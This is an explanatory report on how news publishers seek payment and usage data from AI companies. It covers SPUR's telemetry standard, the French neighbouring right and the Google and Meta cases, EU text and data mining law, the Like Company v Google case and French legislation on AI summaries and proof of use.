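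An auditor could run a fairly simple check by asking an assistant a few hundred questions about recent news and comparing the sources it cited with those in the company's reports. This would catch citations missing from the reports, but the auditor would need access to the company's internal records to find groundings that leave no visible trace in the answer. Until someone has that access, Langer seems right that the figures can indicate a direction but are not reliable enough for invoices.

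### Whether AI companies will take part

Adoption is voluntary, and no AI company had committed to the standard when it was released. The firmest promises came from intermediaries. Besides TollBit, the licensing start-ups Redpine and Monetization OS told SPUR that they planned to build the five events into their products. Microsoft and Fastly attended a workshop in London to comment on the draft, which did not commit them to anything. Springer said, "By no means did OpenAI come and comment on our standard", and added that OpenAI knew about it.

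SPUR is developing software to make the standard easier for AI companies to adopt and plans pilots with technology and AI companies, which Springer did not name. It is unclear whether any pilots had started by December 2026, or whether any major AI developer had begun sending reports in SPUR's format.

The coalition has also created a Licensing Advisory Board to bring AI companies into the discussion. In an announcement quoted in *Controlling the Machines* (Sweeting, 2026), SPUR said the board was for organisations that build or own the technical infrastructure between publishers and AI systems, and for those that license journalism for AI or plan to. SPUR wants the companies that will have to run the standards to help shape and agree them. Springer expected about 20 members, all by invitation, and a first meeting in October.

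SPUR invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to take part, but none had confirmed by 5 October, when Abu-Fadel's article appeared. Google said that it "frequently" engages with SPUR and other associations, and the other four had not responded to questions. Mistral, which already pays AFP for news, was not among the five named. A place on the board for Mistral would help AFP, because Mistral could test the standard without first having to be persuaded to pay for news.

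Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have begun to introduce their own usage reporting, according to Springer. Google is also testing payments to publishers for their contributions to AI answers, separately from SPUR. These projects suggest that AI companies can count their use of news. They also reduce the companies' need for SPUR's standard, since each can give publishers some figures while deciding what to count. Publishers would then struggle to compare Google's figures with OpenAI's. Google also both calculates a publisher's contribution and decides the payment.

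An AI company has other reasons not to take part. Reporting its use of news costs money and reveals how much it depends on journalism, which publishers could use against it in negotiations or in court. Unlicensed access is also easy. Springer said that companies can use free credits from services such as Exa and Parallel, which collect web content for AI systems, much faster than they can negotiate permission. If an assistant gets a newspaper's article from such a service, the newspaper may not know which AI company used it.

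Sweeting, who writes a newsletter on copyright and technology, compared SPUR's ambition to the Hollywood studios' control of the DVD. The studios licensed the encryption on their discs, and manufacturers had to accept their conditions to make players that could show Hollywood films, which let the studios influence how the players worked. Sweeting thought SPUR had the right aim but might be too late, because AI companies had already developed their technology and shaped their users' habits without publishers. The studios also had more leverage than any single newspaper does, because a DVD player was of little use without their films.

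Buttle expects the market to give AI companies a reason to report usage. He told Langer that a company unwilling to send the data would probably lose access to the most valuable content on the internet. For this to happen, publishers would have to block crawlers and scraping services effectively, and members whose contracts lack usage reporting would have to demand it when they renew. The Guardian and the Financial Times, both SPUR founders, have agreements with OpenAI, and their next negotiations will be an early test of whether the founders insist on their own standard.

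Legal liability could be a stronger incentive. Sweeting pointed to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, the largest ever. The settlement shows that copyright claims can become expensive, but the case concerned pirated books, so it does not show what a court would award for retrieving a news page. Buttle thought that a US court ruling against retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system retrieves documents and bases its answers on them, would probably create a licensing market. Without such a ruling, he would not predict when publishers might earn money from usage. Cosmin Ene, who advocates payment per use, expected nothing meaningful for 12 to 24 months.

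Governments could also require AI companies to report their use of news. Sweeting was doubtful, because attempts to make a particular technical standard compulsory have a poor record. A law could avoid part of this difficulty by requiring disclosure without prescribing a format. Companies could then comply by using SPUR's standard, or keep their own systems if these provided the same information.

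Publishers have started seeking political support for measurement. Before the summit between the EU and Canada on 29 and 30 October, seven publisher groups asked the leaders to protect news from AI search summaries (Rijo, 2026, *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*). The groups backed SPUR's telemetry standard and asked for a pledge in the summit's declaration, including a commitment to monitor how AI systems use news. It is unclear whether the leaders agreed. Even if they did, a summit declaration is a political statement, and the EU and Canada would each have to pass legislation before an AI company had to report anything to AFP or Radio France.

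## The French neighbouring right for press publishers and news agencies

French law obliges online services to give publishers figures on how the services use news, even if no licence requires it. This duty is part of the neighbouring right that France created in July 2019 for press publishers and news agencies. An online service needs the holder's permission to reproduce a press publication, and the holder can charge for it. Google began to pay only after the competition authority intervened, and Meta's agreements ran out in the winter of 2024-25. In November 2026 Parliament passed a second law to make the right easier to enforce.

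### Who holds the right and what it covers

The right comes from Article 15 of EU Directive 2019/790, which gives publishers control over copying their press publications and making them available to the public online. It binds "information society service providers", a broad EU term that includes search engines, social networks and news aggregators. It does not apply to private or non-commercial uses by individuals, to hyperlinks, or to single words and very short extracts.

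France added the right to its Intellectual Property Code, from Article L. 218-1 onwards, almost two years before the EU's deadline. In *La Légitimité du nouveau droit voisin de l'éditeur de presse*, the legal scholar Lebois summarises the French definition of a press publication as a collection of journalistic works, including photographs and videos, within a regularly updated periodical that has a single title and provides information on current events or other subjects. The collection must consist mainly of written work, and scientific journals are excluded.

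Only publishers established in the EU benefit from Article 15. *Ouest-France* and *L'Équipe* therefore hold a right that SPUR's five British founders and *The New York Times* generally lack. The British and American publishers can still rely on copyright, but they have no equivalent of the French duty to supply data.

The directive covers news agencies less clearly than the French law does. Article 15 grants the right to "publishers", and agencies are mentioned only in recital 55, part of the explanatory text before the articles. Under that recital, an agency counts as a publisher when it publishes press publications as the directive defines them. The definition requires a publication to inform the general public, which a feed sold to newsrooms may not do. In a member state that copied the directive word for word, an agency might first have to argue that its feed qualifies.

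The French law names agencies beside publishers as holders in their own right, and its definition omits the reference to the general public. On the day of the final vote, the French federation of news agencies (FFAP) celebrated "a great victory" (translated from French) in *Droits voisins* (2019) and noted that France was the first country to transpose Article 15. Under this law, AFP's position is strongest in France. Each country applies its own version of the right, so AFP may have a weaker claim when a platform shows the same dispatch to a reader elsewhere in the EU.

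### How it differs from authors' copyright

Copyright and the neighbouring right usually both apply to a news article. The copyright belongs first to the journalist who wrote it, although French employment law gives the employer much of the control over its use. The neighbouring right belongs to the publisher or news agency from the start and rewards its investment in producing the news.

| | Authors' copyright | Neighbouring right |
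|---|---|---|
| First holder | Journalist or photographer | Press publisher or news agency |
| What it protects | An original work | A press publication, without a separate test of originality |
| Whom it binds | Anyone who copies the work | Online services |
| How long it lasts | 70 years after the author's death | Two years, counted from the 1 January after publication |

The neighbouring right saves publishers a lot of legal work. A newspaper suing a search engine for copyright infringement over 10,000 articles might have to show that each article was original and that it had acquired the rights from each author. Under the neighbouring right, it mainly has to show that it published them.

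The neighbouring right lasts only two years. Communia's *TL;DR Article 15*, a guide to the directive, explains that the term runs from 1 January of the year after publication. If AFP published the result of a mayoral run-off in March 2026, its neighbouring right in the dispatch would last until the end of December 2028. Most of AFP's archive is therefore already outside the right and protected only by copyright. The term is long enough to cover recent news, the kind that AI assistants retrieve to ground their answers, though it is disputed whether the right applies to those answers.

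### A dispatch, a photograph and a two-line extract

The election dispatch is the easiest case. AFP publishes this journalistic text under its own editorial responsibility in a constantly updated service, so a search engine needs AFP's permission under French law to reproduce a paragraph of it. Like copyright, the right does not cover mere facts, as Communia's guide points out.

When a regional newspaper republishes an AFP dispatch, an extract from the newspaper's page may involve both companies' rights, because its website is also a press publication. AFP can claim payment for its text and the newspaper for its publication, but the search engine will resist paying the full price twice. The law sets no formula for dividing the money. Unless AFP and the newspaper agree on a split by contract, a platform can tell AFP that it has already paid the newspaper, and this has been a point of dispute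 with Google.

The neighbouring right covers an AFP photograph of the winning candidate when it accompanies the dispatch or a newspaper's article, since the French definition expressly includes photographs. A search engine that displays the picture as a thumbnail reproduces the whole image at a smaller size, so the thumbnail is hardly a very short extract. Protection is less certain if a platform takes the photograph from a picture library that contains little text, because a press publication must consist mainly of written work. AFP would then do better to rely on copyright, which protects an original photograph wherever it appears.

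Two lines of text under a search result are the hardest to classify. Neither the directive nor the French law sets a maximum number of words for a "very short extract", but Article L. 211-3-1 of the French law says the exception must not make the right ineffective. This happens in particular when the extract replaces the publication or spares the reader from consulting it. Two lines that introduce the election and break off before the result probably qualify as a very short extract. If they give the winner, the margin and the turnout in the newspaper's words, many readers will need nothing more, and the publisher has a good argument that the exception no longer applies.

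### How the law assesses payment

Article L. 218-4 bases the payment on the platform's direct and indirect revenue from using press publications, and allows a lump sum where a calculation is impractical. It also lists factors for setting the amount, which the culture committee of the Sénat, France's upper house, proposed in 2019. These are how much the publisher or agency invests, how far its publications contribute to political and general news, and how much the platform uses them. The first two favour AFP, which maintains reporters around the world and produces mostly general news.

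Counting indirect revenue can greatly increase what publishers are paid. Suppose, with invented figures, that a search engine earns €2 million a year from advertisements beside press extracts. News also brings people back to the search engine, where they later search for flights or shoes, and the parties attribute another €3 million to this effect. If publishers receive 5%, they get €100,000 on direct revenue alone and €250,000 on both. The platform has a strong incentive to dispute the higher figure, and it holds most of the evidence.

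For this reason the same article requires online services to supply information about their users' use of press publications, and any other information needed to assess the payment transparently. This duty applies before the parties sign an agreement, so it is much closer than SPUR's standard to AFP's demand for measurement before negotiation. But the 2019 law set no format for the figures and no specific penalty for withholding them. A publisher that received nothing had to go to court or to the competition authority.

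Article L. 218-5 entitles journalists and other authors to an "appropriate and equitable" share of the money. Under the wording that the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, adopted in May 2019, a company agreement normally sets this share, which does not count as salary. In an AFP dispatch published by Blick as *La France adopte une loi pour que Google et Meta paient* (2026), the journalists' union SNJ complained that many professional journalists had still received nothing after seven years. The union blamed the publishers, so a platform's payment to a media company is weak evidence that its reporters have benefited.

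### Google's first response

Senator David Assouline, who wrote the law, told journalists in 2019 that "the publishers hold the balance of power under the law", as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. Google showed otherwise within weeks. In September 2019, before the right took effect, it announced that it would stop displaying extracts and thumbnails from French publications unless the publishers let it do so free of charge.

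This response to the right of refusal appeared lawful, since a publisher could refuse permission and Google would then show only a headline and link. But search results with an extract and a photograph attract more visits. If a newspaper received 100 visits a day with them and 60 without, it would lose 40 visits a day by refusing, and some of those readers would go to competitors that had accepted. Most publishers gave Google the free licence.

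Google argued that it sold advertisements, not search results, and that it already helped publishers by sending them billions of visits. The argument has some force for a newspaper with its own website, although the visits are not necessarily worth as much as the content. It is much weaker for AFP because clicks matter little to the agency.

The competition authority could act on the 2019 complaints from AFP and the publishers' groups because Google handled about 90% of searches in France. The titles in the case file got between 26% and 90% of their incoming traffic from search engines, so their publishers could not simply do without Google. At a later hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the authority said it suspected Google of abusing its dominant position because the company had imposed conditions without discussion, had in effect offered every publisher a price of zero, and seemed to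 be getting around a law meant to share revenue more fairly.

### Orders, fines and commitments from 2020 to 2024

In April 2020 the authority ordered Google to negotiate in good faith with any publisher or agency that asked, and to make an offer within three months. The payment had to cover use since October 2019. Google also had to keep displaying the content during the talks, so publishers no longer faced the threat of losing that display, which had made them accept no payment. The Paris court of appeal largely upheld these interim measures in October 2020.

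In July 2021 the authority fined Google €500 million for disobeying this order. It found that Google had steered the talks towards Showcase, a new product for which publishers would supply selected articles, without putting a separate value on the extracts it already displayed. Google had also tried to count only the advertising revenue from search pages that showed press content. The authority also found that Google had refused to pay news agencies for work that appeared in other companies' publications. This finding was at least as important for AFP, because most of the public reads an agency's work in those publications, and the refusal would have removed much of the value of AFP's right. Google also faced penalties of up to €900,000 a day if it failed to make proper offers within two months.

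In June 2022, after AFP had reached an agreement with Google, the authority made Google's commitments binding and closed the main case without a further fine. Google promised to negotiate on transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria, to provide the necessary data and to make an offer within three months. If the talks failed, an arbitral tribunal could set the payment. An independent trustee would monitor compliance. Google also dropped its appeal against the €500 million fine. The commitments last five years, so they expire in 2027 unless the authority renews them.

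In March 2024 the authority fined Google again, this time €250 million, for breaching several of these commitments. Google had failed to cooperate fully with the trustee, and its method of calculating payments was too opaque for publishers to check. It had also undervalued indirect revenue and set a threshold below which a publisher received nothing. Google agreed not to contest the facts and proposed corrective measures.

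Part of the decision concerned Bard, the chatbot that Google launched in the EU in July 2023 and later renamed Gemini. Google had used content from publishers and agencies to train the model behind Bard without telling them or the authority. Until late September 2023, it also gave them no technical way to refuse this use without affecting how their content appeared in other Google services. A newspaper that wanted to stay out of Bard therefore risked its place in search results, much as it had in 2019 when it wanted to be paid for extracts.

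In its finding on Bard, the authority punished Google for breaking its promises of transparency and fair negotiation. An AI company that had made no such promises could not have committed the same breach. The authority expressly left open whether the neighbouring right covers the use of news by an AI service.

Google has continued to dispute what news is worth. For two and a half months it removed results from EU publishers for 1% of its users in eight European countries, and it reported in March 2025 that its advertising revenue had not measurably changed. At the request of magazine publishers, a Paris court had stopped it from including France. The experiment is useful evidence on direct revenue, but Google designed it and has an interest in a low figure. It also could not show what would happen if people learned over several years that Google was a poor place to find news.

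The two fines total €750 million, none of which went to the press, as Senator Michel Laugier pointed out in a debate reported by AFP and carried by Blick. The fines made refusal expensive for Google, but publishers still had to negotiate for their money and return to the authority when Google introduced a new use. Apig did so over Google's AI summaries in August 2026, less than a year before the commitments could expire.

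### Meta, X and the limits of competition law

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, at first reached agreements more readily. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Related rights* (2026), the competition authority's summary of its latest decisions, Meta signed with Apig in December 2021 and with the collective management organisation DVP in June 2024. Meta paid DVP's members for use up to the end of 2024 and Apig's members for use up to the end of January 2025. The parties could not agree on new terms, and Meta has paid neither group for any later period covered by the decisions.

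They disagreed about the calculation and the services to include. Meta wanted to use its own method and count only content that users posted on Facebook, which would have left out Instagram. Apig and DVP complained that they could not judge Meta's offers because it withheld information, or supplied it late and in an unsuitable form. In July 2026 the authority found these practices likely to be an abuse of a dominant position. It ordered Meta to provide the data within 15 days, to negotiate over use since the beginning of 2025, and to leave the display of the publishers' content unchanged during the talks.

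Meta lost its appeals at the end of October, as Reuters' *Meta loses appeals against interim measures imposed by French regulators* (2026) reported. The orders remain interim measures because the authority has yet to decide whether Meta broke competition law. An order to negotiate also does not set a price.

The competition authority could act against Google and Meta because each probably dominates a market. A smaller platform can refuse to pay without abusing a dominant position, and the 2019 law left publishers to enforce the neighbouring right against such platforms in the civil courts.

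AFP took this route against X, formerly Twitter, in August 2023, when it asked a Paris court for an urgent order to make X hand over the data needed to assess a payment. X's owner, Elon Musk, called the request "bizarre" and objected that AFP wanted money for traffic that X sent to its site. His objection did not address the immediate request, which was for information. AFP had not yet asked the court to set a sum.

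Several newspapers, including *Le Monde* and *Le Figaro*, brought similar claims and won a court order in May 2024 requiring X to hand over data. They sued X again that November, saying it had not complied. Blick's AFP dispatch of 19 November 2026 mentions ongoing proceedings against X, Microsoft and LinkedIn. It is unclear whether AFP's case is among them, or whether X ever gave the agency the data. More than three years after AFP went to court, the case has produced no publicly known payment.

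### Meta v AGCOM

Italy gives these disputes to a regulator. Its law requires platforms to negotiate with publishers and supply the data needed to calculate a payment, and forbids them to make the publishers' content less visible in search results during the talks. If the parties cannot agree, the communications regulator AGCOM determines the amount, according to Eunews (2026). AGCOM also sets the criteria and can penalise a platform that withholds information.

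Meta challenged AGCOM's rules in an Italian court, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. Meta argued that the Italian system went beyond Article 15, which gives publishers a right to permit or forbid use of their publications and does not mention fair compensation. The objection was serious because the directive was meant to harmonise the law across the EU. If Meta had won, France would have found it very hard to give a regulator similar powers.

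On 12 May 2026 the Court ruled that member states may entitle publishers to fair remuneration when they authorise an online service to use their publications. According to the title of its press release, Court of Justice of the European Union's *Member States may make provision for publishers of press publications* (2026), the remuneration must be payment for that permission. A state therefore cannot use Article 15 to impose a general tax on platforms to benefit the press. A platform that uses no protected content should owe nothing, and a publisher must remain free to refuse permission or grant it for free.

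The Court also accepted the supporting obligations. It acknowledged that they restrict a platform's freedom to conduct its business, but considered them proportionate to the aim of protecting intellectual property and media pluralism. It found that a fine of up to 1% of turnover was not manifestly unreasonable. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Meta v. AGCOM* adds that, in the Court's view, the regulator's role in setting compensation helps balance bargaining power and leaves the negotiations private in nature.

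The judgment settles the questions of EU law but does not decide Meta's action against AGCOM, as PPC Land's *CJEU backs Italy's publisher pay rules in Meta challenge* (2026) pointed out. The Italian court has to apply the judgment to the case, and it is unclear whether it has done so. The French publishers' association Apig (2026) welcomed the judgment the day after it was issued as support for a bill then before the French Senate, and stressed that Article 15 applies to every online service provider.

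### The French law of November 2026

That bill has since become law. The deputy Erwan Balanant presented it to the National Assembly's culture committee in February 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires culturelles et de l'éducation* (2025). France notified the text to the European Commission in June 2026 and had to wait until 22 September before adopting it, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Droits voisins* (2026). Satellifacts also reported that the National Assembly approved the final version unanimously on 12 November, that the Senate completed its adoption a week later, and that the president promulgated the law, which appeared in the official journal on 27 November.

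The new law gives the central role to Arcom, France's regulator of broadcasting and digital communication. Arcom can order a platform to supply the data needed to assess a payment, and can fine it up to 1% of its worldwide turnover if it refuses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine could be about $4 billion if Arcom counted the whole group, several times the €750 million that Google has been fined so far. The law also bans platforms from making publications less visible during negotiations, which turns one of the competition authority's orders against Google and Meta into a general rule.

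According to *Droits voisins* (Boero, 2026), Arcom can also set the payment itself. This may matter more than the fines, because under the 2019 law a platform could negotiate for years and lose only legal fees. Now a publisher can expect a decision at the end of the process, and a platform that delays risks having Arcom choose the figure. Arcom does not have to prove that the platform dominates a market, so the new procedure should help AFP against a company such as X more than competition law could.

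The change may also affect the orders against Meta. In July the Autorité de la concurrence said it could reconsider them if legislation changed how the neighbouring right works. Publishers would lose little if Arcom took over quickly, but a gap in oversight between the two regulators would give Meta another reason to wait.

Arcom will have difficulty setting a price because it has to work from data that the platforms produce and put a value on indirect revenue. Platforms can also challenge its decisions in court. The press will not automatically receive a share of the fines, although Laugier asked the government to study paying part of them to publishers and agencies. SNJ, the journalists' union, called the bill "remarkably empty" for journalists (translated from French) because it concentrates on what platforms owe to media companies.

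Marc Feuillée, Apig's president, said platforms would no longer be able to drag out negotiations or hide what they do with publishers' content. He also warned that Arcom needed the resources to apply the law, and that whether it got them would depend on the 2027 budget. The warning is reasonable, because Google and Meta can afford all the lawyers and economists they need, and Arcom will have to check their figures with whatever staff the state provides.

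## What EU and French law says about AI training and AI answers

Arcom can set a price only for uses of news that the neighbouring right covers, and the EU's highest court has not yet decided how far that right covers uses by AI systems. EU law probably lets a company copy news articles for free to train a model, unless the publisher has objected. The company may need permission if its assistant retrieves an article to answer a question, depending on how the assistant got the article and how much of its wording remains in the answer.

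### Training and the text and data mining exception

To train a language model, a company first collects copies of an enormous number of documents. Copying a protected work normally requires permission, so the company needs either a licence or a legal exception.

Article 4 of EU Directive 2019/790 allows text and data mining as an exception to both copyright and the neighbouring right, without payment to the rights holder. The directive defines such mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data" in digital form to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. An economist who copies ten years of newspaper articles to count how often they mention inflation is mining them in this sense. Companies with lawful access to the works may use the exception for profit and keep their copies for as long as the analysis requires.

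Rights holders can opt out under Article 4(3) by expressly reserving the use of their works "in an appropriate manner". For content on the public internet, the directive's example is a machine-readable reservation. Most publishers use robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may collect from a website. An opt-out does not bind research organisations and museums that mine works for scientific research, because Article 3 gives them a separate exception.

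It is less clear whether a sentence in a website's legal notice is enough. In a case about a photograph in an AI training dataset, the Hamburg regional court suggested in 2024 that it might be, because software can now interpret ordinary language. The appeal court was stricter in December 2025, at least for copying done in 2021. A newspaper is therefore safer using both a notice and robots.txt.

Robots.txt works poorly for a news agency because it applies to a website, not to a text. If AFP's own site excludes a training crawler but a client newspaper's site allows it, the crawler can collect the same dispatch from the newspaper. AFP can object as the rights holder, but no court has settled whether an objection on AFP's site binds a crawler that found the text elsewhere. An opt-out also comes too late for models that have already been trained.

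Publishers and AI companies disagree about whether the exception covers generative AI. The companies can argue that the definition is broad enough to include training, which is an automated technique that extracts patterns from text. Opponents reply that legislators could not have had ChatGPT in mind when the EU adopted the directive in 2019, and that learning to write articles is different from extracting information about them. They also rely on copyright law's three-step test, under which an exception must apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably harm the rights holder. Since some AI companies pay for training data, free copying arguably undermines an existing market.

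The opt-out is a good answer to this last argument if it works. A publisher that opts out can still sell its archive to an AI company, so the exception does not destroy the market. But if its articles reach the training data through other websites, the publisher has much less to sell.

The Court of Justice has not decided the point, but an advocate general, who gives the judges independent advice, addressed it on 3 November 2026. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, argued that the exception generally permits training large language models and that the three-step test does not change this. He called some of his views on training provisional. He also concluded that training is not an "online use" of a press publication. The neighbouring right covers only online uses, so on this view publishers that object to training must rely on copyright.

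Even if the exception covers training, it may not cover copies of works that a trained model retains. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics because its models had memorised them and could reproduce them almost word for word. The court did not accept that the text and data mining exception covered these copies. A publisher could make a similar claim if a model reproduced one of its articles without retrieving it, though models memorise popular lyrics much more readily than ordinary news reports.

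### What the AI Act adds

Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, copyright law still determines the scope of the exception. But Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the directive. This is a strong argument that the EU legislature expected the exception to apply to AI training, since the requirement to respect opt-outs would otherwise have no purpose.

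Providers must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, they have to name large public datasets and list the top 10% of domain names by volume of content collected from the web. Smaller providers can list fewer. A newspaper may find its website in the summary, but it won't learn which articles the provider copied. AFP will learn even less, because a dispatch collected from a newspaper's site counts towards the newspaper's domain. The summary generally doesn't cover articles that an assistant retrieves while answering questions.

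These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can demand information, restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine for breaching the copyright duties is publicly known. Fines would not go to publishers, so a newspaper that wants compensation still has to bring a copyright claim.

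According to the Act's preamble, the copyright policy must cover any model sold in the EU, even one trained elsewhere. This matters because most large developers are American and can argue that American law governs copying in the United States. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have signed a voluntary EU code of practice, promising to follow robots.txt and not to bypass paywalls when collecting training data. Meta refused to sign it.

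### Facts and wording in AI answers

Suppose the newspaper's election report begins: "After a night of recounts and frayed tempers, Claire Morel clung on to the town hall by 212 votes." If an assistant answers "Claire Morel won by 212 votes", it has taken only facts, which nobody owns, even if a reporter waited all night for them. If it answers that Morel "clung on to the town hall by 212 votes after a night of frayed tempers", it has kept much of the newspaper's wording.

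Under copyright, even a short extract can count as copying if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. The Court of Justice held in 2009 that eleven consecutive words from a newspaper article could be enough, in a case about Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring company. The neighbouring right needs a different test because it doesn't depend on originality.

Even if an answer contains only facts, the assistant may have copied the whole report into the model's input to produce it. A court therefore has to consider both that copy and the text the user read.

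### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice is now considering these questions in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), its first case on generative AI. Like Company runs several Hungarian websites, including balatonkornyeke.hu, which covers the Lake Balaton area and relies on advertising revenue. In July 2023 the site reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Google's chatbot for a summary of the article.

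The chatbot described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water, and mentioned critics who worried about the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026). The figures are also inconsistent, since a rectangular pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

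Like Company sued Google in a Budapest regional court. It claimed Google had used its articles to train the models behind Bard, later renamed Gemini, and that the chatbot had repeatedly reproduced them and made them available to the public between June 2023 and May 2024. The company relied only on the neighbouring right, not copyright. Google argued, among other things, that publishers who put articles online for everyone to read implicitly allow chatbots to reuse them.

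The Hungarian court referred four questions to the EU Court of Justice. It asked whether training involves reproducing press publications, and whether the text and data mining exception allows this. It also asked whether a chatbot's answer can reproduce an article or make it available to the public, and whether the provider is responsible when a user's request prompted the answer.

Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the training questions, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles and because he did not regard training as an online use. His view that the exception covers training is therefore an additional remark, which the judges can ignore without rejecting the rest of his opinion.

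Szpunar proposed that a chatbot's answers can infringe the neighbouring right if the system gets the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. Paraphrasing alone would not be enough for Google to avoid infringement. He also rejected Google's argument about implicit permission.

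The provider would be responsible for such copying if it was inherent in the provider's business model, or if the provider had not taken credible and effective measures against it, according to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on the Advocate General's opinion. An answer would generally make an article available to the public only if the article's expression was systematically recognisable, so one chance occurrence would not be enough.

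Under this test, the assistant that wrote only "Claire Morel won by 212 votes" would not infringe the rights of a newspaper with a free website, even though few readers would then need to open the article. The answer about frayed tempers might infringe those rights. If the assistant had bypassed a paywall to retrieve the report, the copy it made in doing so could be unlawful even if its answer contained only the result.

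Szpunar thinks Like Company's example probably fails. It is a poor test case because an answer full of invented details can hardly replace the article. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) had urged the judges to be cautious about using the case to define the limits of AI training and output.

If the Court adopts the test, the law will protect a columnist's work better than a news agency's. An AFP dispatch about an election is useful mainly for its facts, and AFP's plain style leaves little expression to recognise. Fries wants AI companies to pay for "value at the source", but much of that value lies in getting the facts first, which the neighbouring right would not protect. AFP would have more success against an assistant that copied whole sentences, or against a company that broke into AFP's subscriber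 service.

Publishers would also have a reason to put up barriers. It is uncertain whether robots.txt would count as one, because crawlers can ignore it. Blocking Google's main crawler would risk removing a newspaper from ordinary search results.

In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) criticised Szpunar for assuming that publishers can bargain with Google. He counted 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source, and noted that no competition authority had found that publishers have such bargaining power. The French experience supports him. Google was so dominant that the competition authority had to order it to negotiate. This suggests that a favourable judgment would not by itself produce fair payments, though it doesn't make the legal test wrong.

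The Court's Grand Chamber, which hears the most important cases, held a hearing on 10 March 2026, according to Hengeler Mueller, the law firm that represents Google. The judges began deliberating after Szpunar delivered his opinion in November. Judges often follow an advocate general's opinion, but they don't have to. They have not yet announced a judgment. When they do, the Hungarian court will apply it to the dolphin case.

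### The French bill on proof

Whatever the Court decides, a publisher first has to prove that an AI company used its work, and the company holds nearly all the evidence. In December 2025, a group of French senators led by Laure Darcos proposed shifting part of this burden of proof to the AI company. Talks between rights holders and AI companies had failed, and the Sénat hoped the change would push the two sides to reach agreements.

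Under the bill, a court would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if a clue from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. For example, a newspaper might show that a model completed one of the newspaper's paragraphs almost word for word, or that the provider's crawler had visited the article. The provider would then have to prove that it had not used the article, which would usually mean disclosing its records.

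The bill creates no new right, according to the law firm Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026). It presumes that an AI company used the content, not that the use was infringing. If the text and data mining exception covers training and the newspaper never opted out, the company can admit that it trained on the article and still win. The presumption would help most where use is unlawful but hard to prove, such as training on articles whose publisher had opted out. It would also apply to pending cases under the text in the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026).

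Critics think a single clue is too little. Thevenot (2026), in *Amendement N° AC15*, proposed requiring several serious and consistent clues, and warned that rights holders could otherwise abuse the procedure. The concern is reasonable, because the training data of almost any model trained on the web plausibly includes articles from almost any well-known newspaper. But a court would still decide whether the clue was sufficient, and the company could rebut the presumption with records that only it has.

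Bothorel's *Amendement N° AC8* sought to limit the presumption to rights holders who had opted out of text and data mining. This would avoid pointless disputes about lawful training. It would also exclude some publishers whose articles an assistant had used to ground its answers, even though the lack of an opt-out may not make that use lawful.

Another proposal, *Amendement N° AC9* (Bothorel, 2026), would have exempted providers from the presumption if they met the AI Act's transparency duties. The deputies were right to reject it, because a company could have avoided the presumption by publishing a list of domain names, which cannot show whether the company used a particular newspaper article.

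Some feared that the bill breached the constitution or EU law. According to the Sénat, the Conseil d'État, the state's legal adviser, dispelled those fears in its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026), adopted in March, but recommended some adjustments. The Sénat passed the bill unanimously on 8 April.

Szczepanski (2026) predicted in *After the Senate, the Darcos AI Bill Faces Its True Test* that the bill would have a harder time in the Assemblée nationale because of industry pressure and government hesitation. The Assemblée's culture committee approved the bill unanimously, but deputies, mostly from President Macron's Renaissance party, then filed more than a hundred amendments. Electron Libre reported that this took the bill off the agenda for the full chamber in June. In July, Maurel asked the government to schedule a debate (*Inscription à l'ordre du jour de la PPL dite Darcos*).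 It is unclear whether the government has since set a date, so publishers cannot yet rely on the presumption.

### Google's AI summaries in France

Google's AI summaries are the first large test of these rules in France. Google extended AI Overviews to nine European countries in March 2025 but left out France, without explaining why. On 29 June 2026, it wrote to about 450 French publishers to announce the launch. In *AI Overviews en France* (Journal du Net, 2026), Stephanie Himoff of the advertising company Teads listed Google's three promises. Publishers could withdraw without losing their place in ordinary results, they would get figures on how often their content appeared in the AI features, and Google would pay under the neighbouring right for content in the summaries.

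Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July. Its Gemini model generates the summaries (Journal du Net, *Google lance AI Overviews en France sans concertation*, 2026). AI Mode is a separate feature that lets users chat with the search engine.

Publishers can withdraw through a setting in Search Console, Google's service for website owners. The setting applies to a whole domain, so a newspaper cannot withhold only its investigations. Google removes the content from both AI features within one or two days. The setting doesn't affect training, which publishers have to refuse separately with a robots.txt instruction called Google-Extended, according to PPC Land's *Google faces French complaint as AI summaries cut traffic*. Google introduced the setting in June, the day the British competition authority ordered it to give publishers such a choice. Controls for individual pages are due in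 March 2027.

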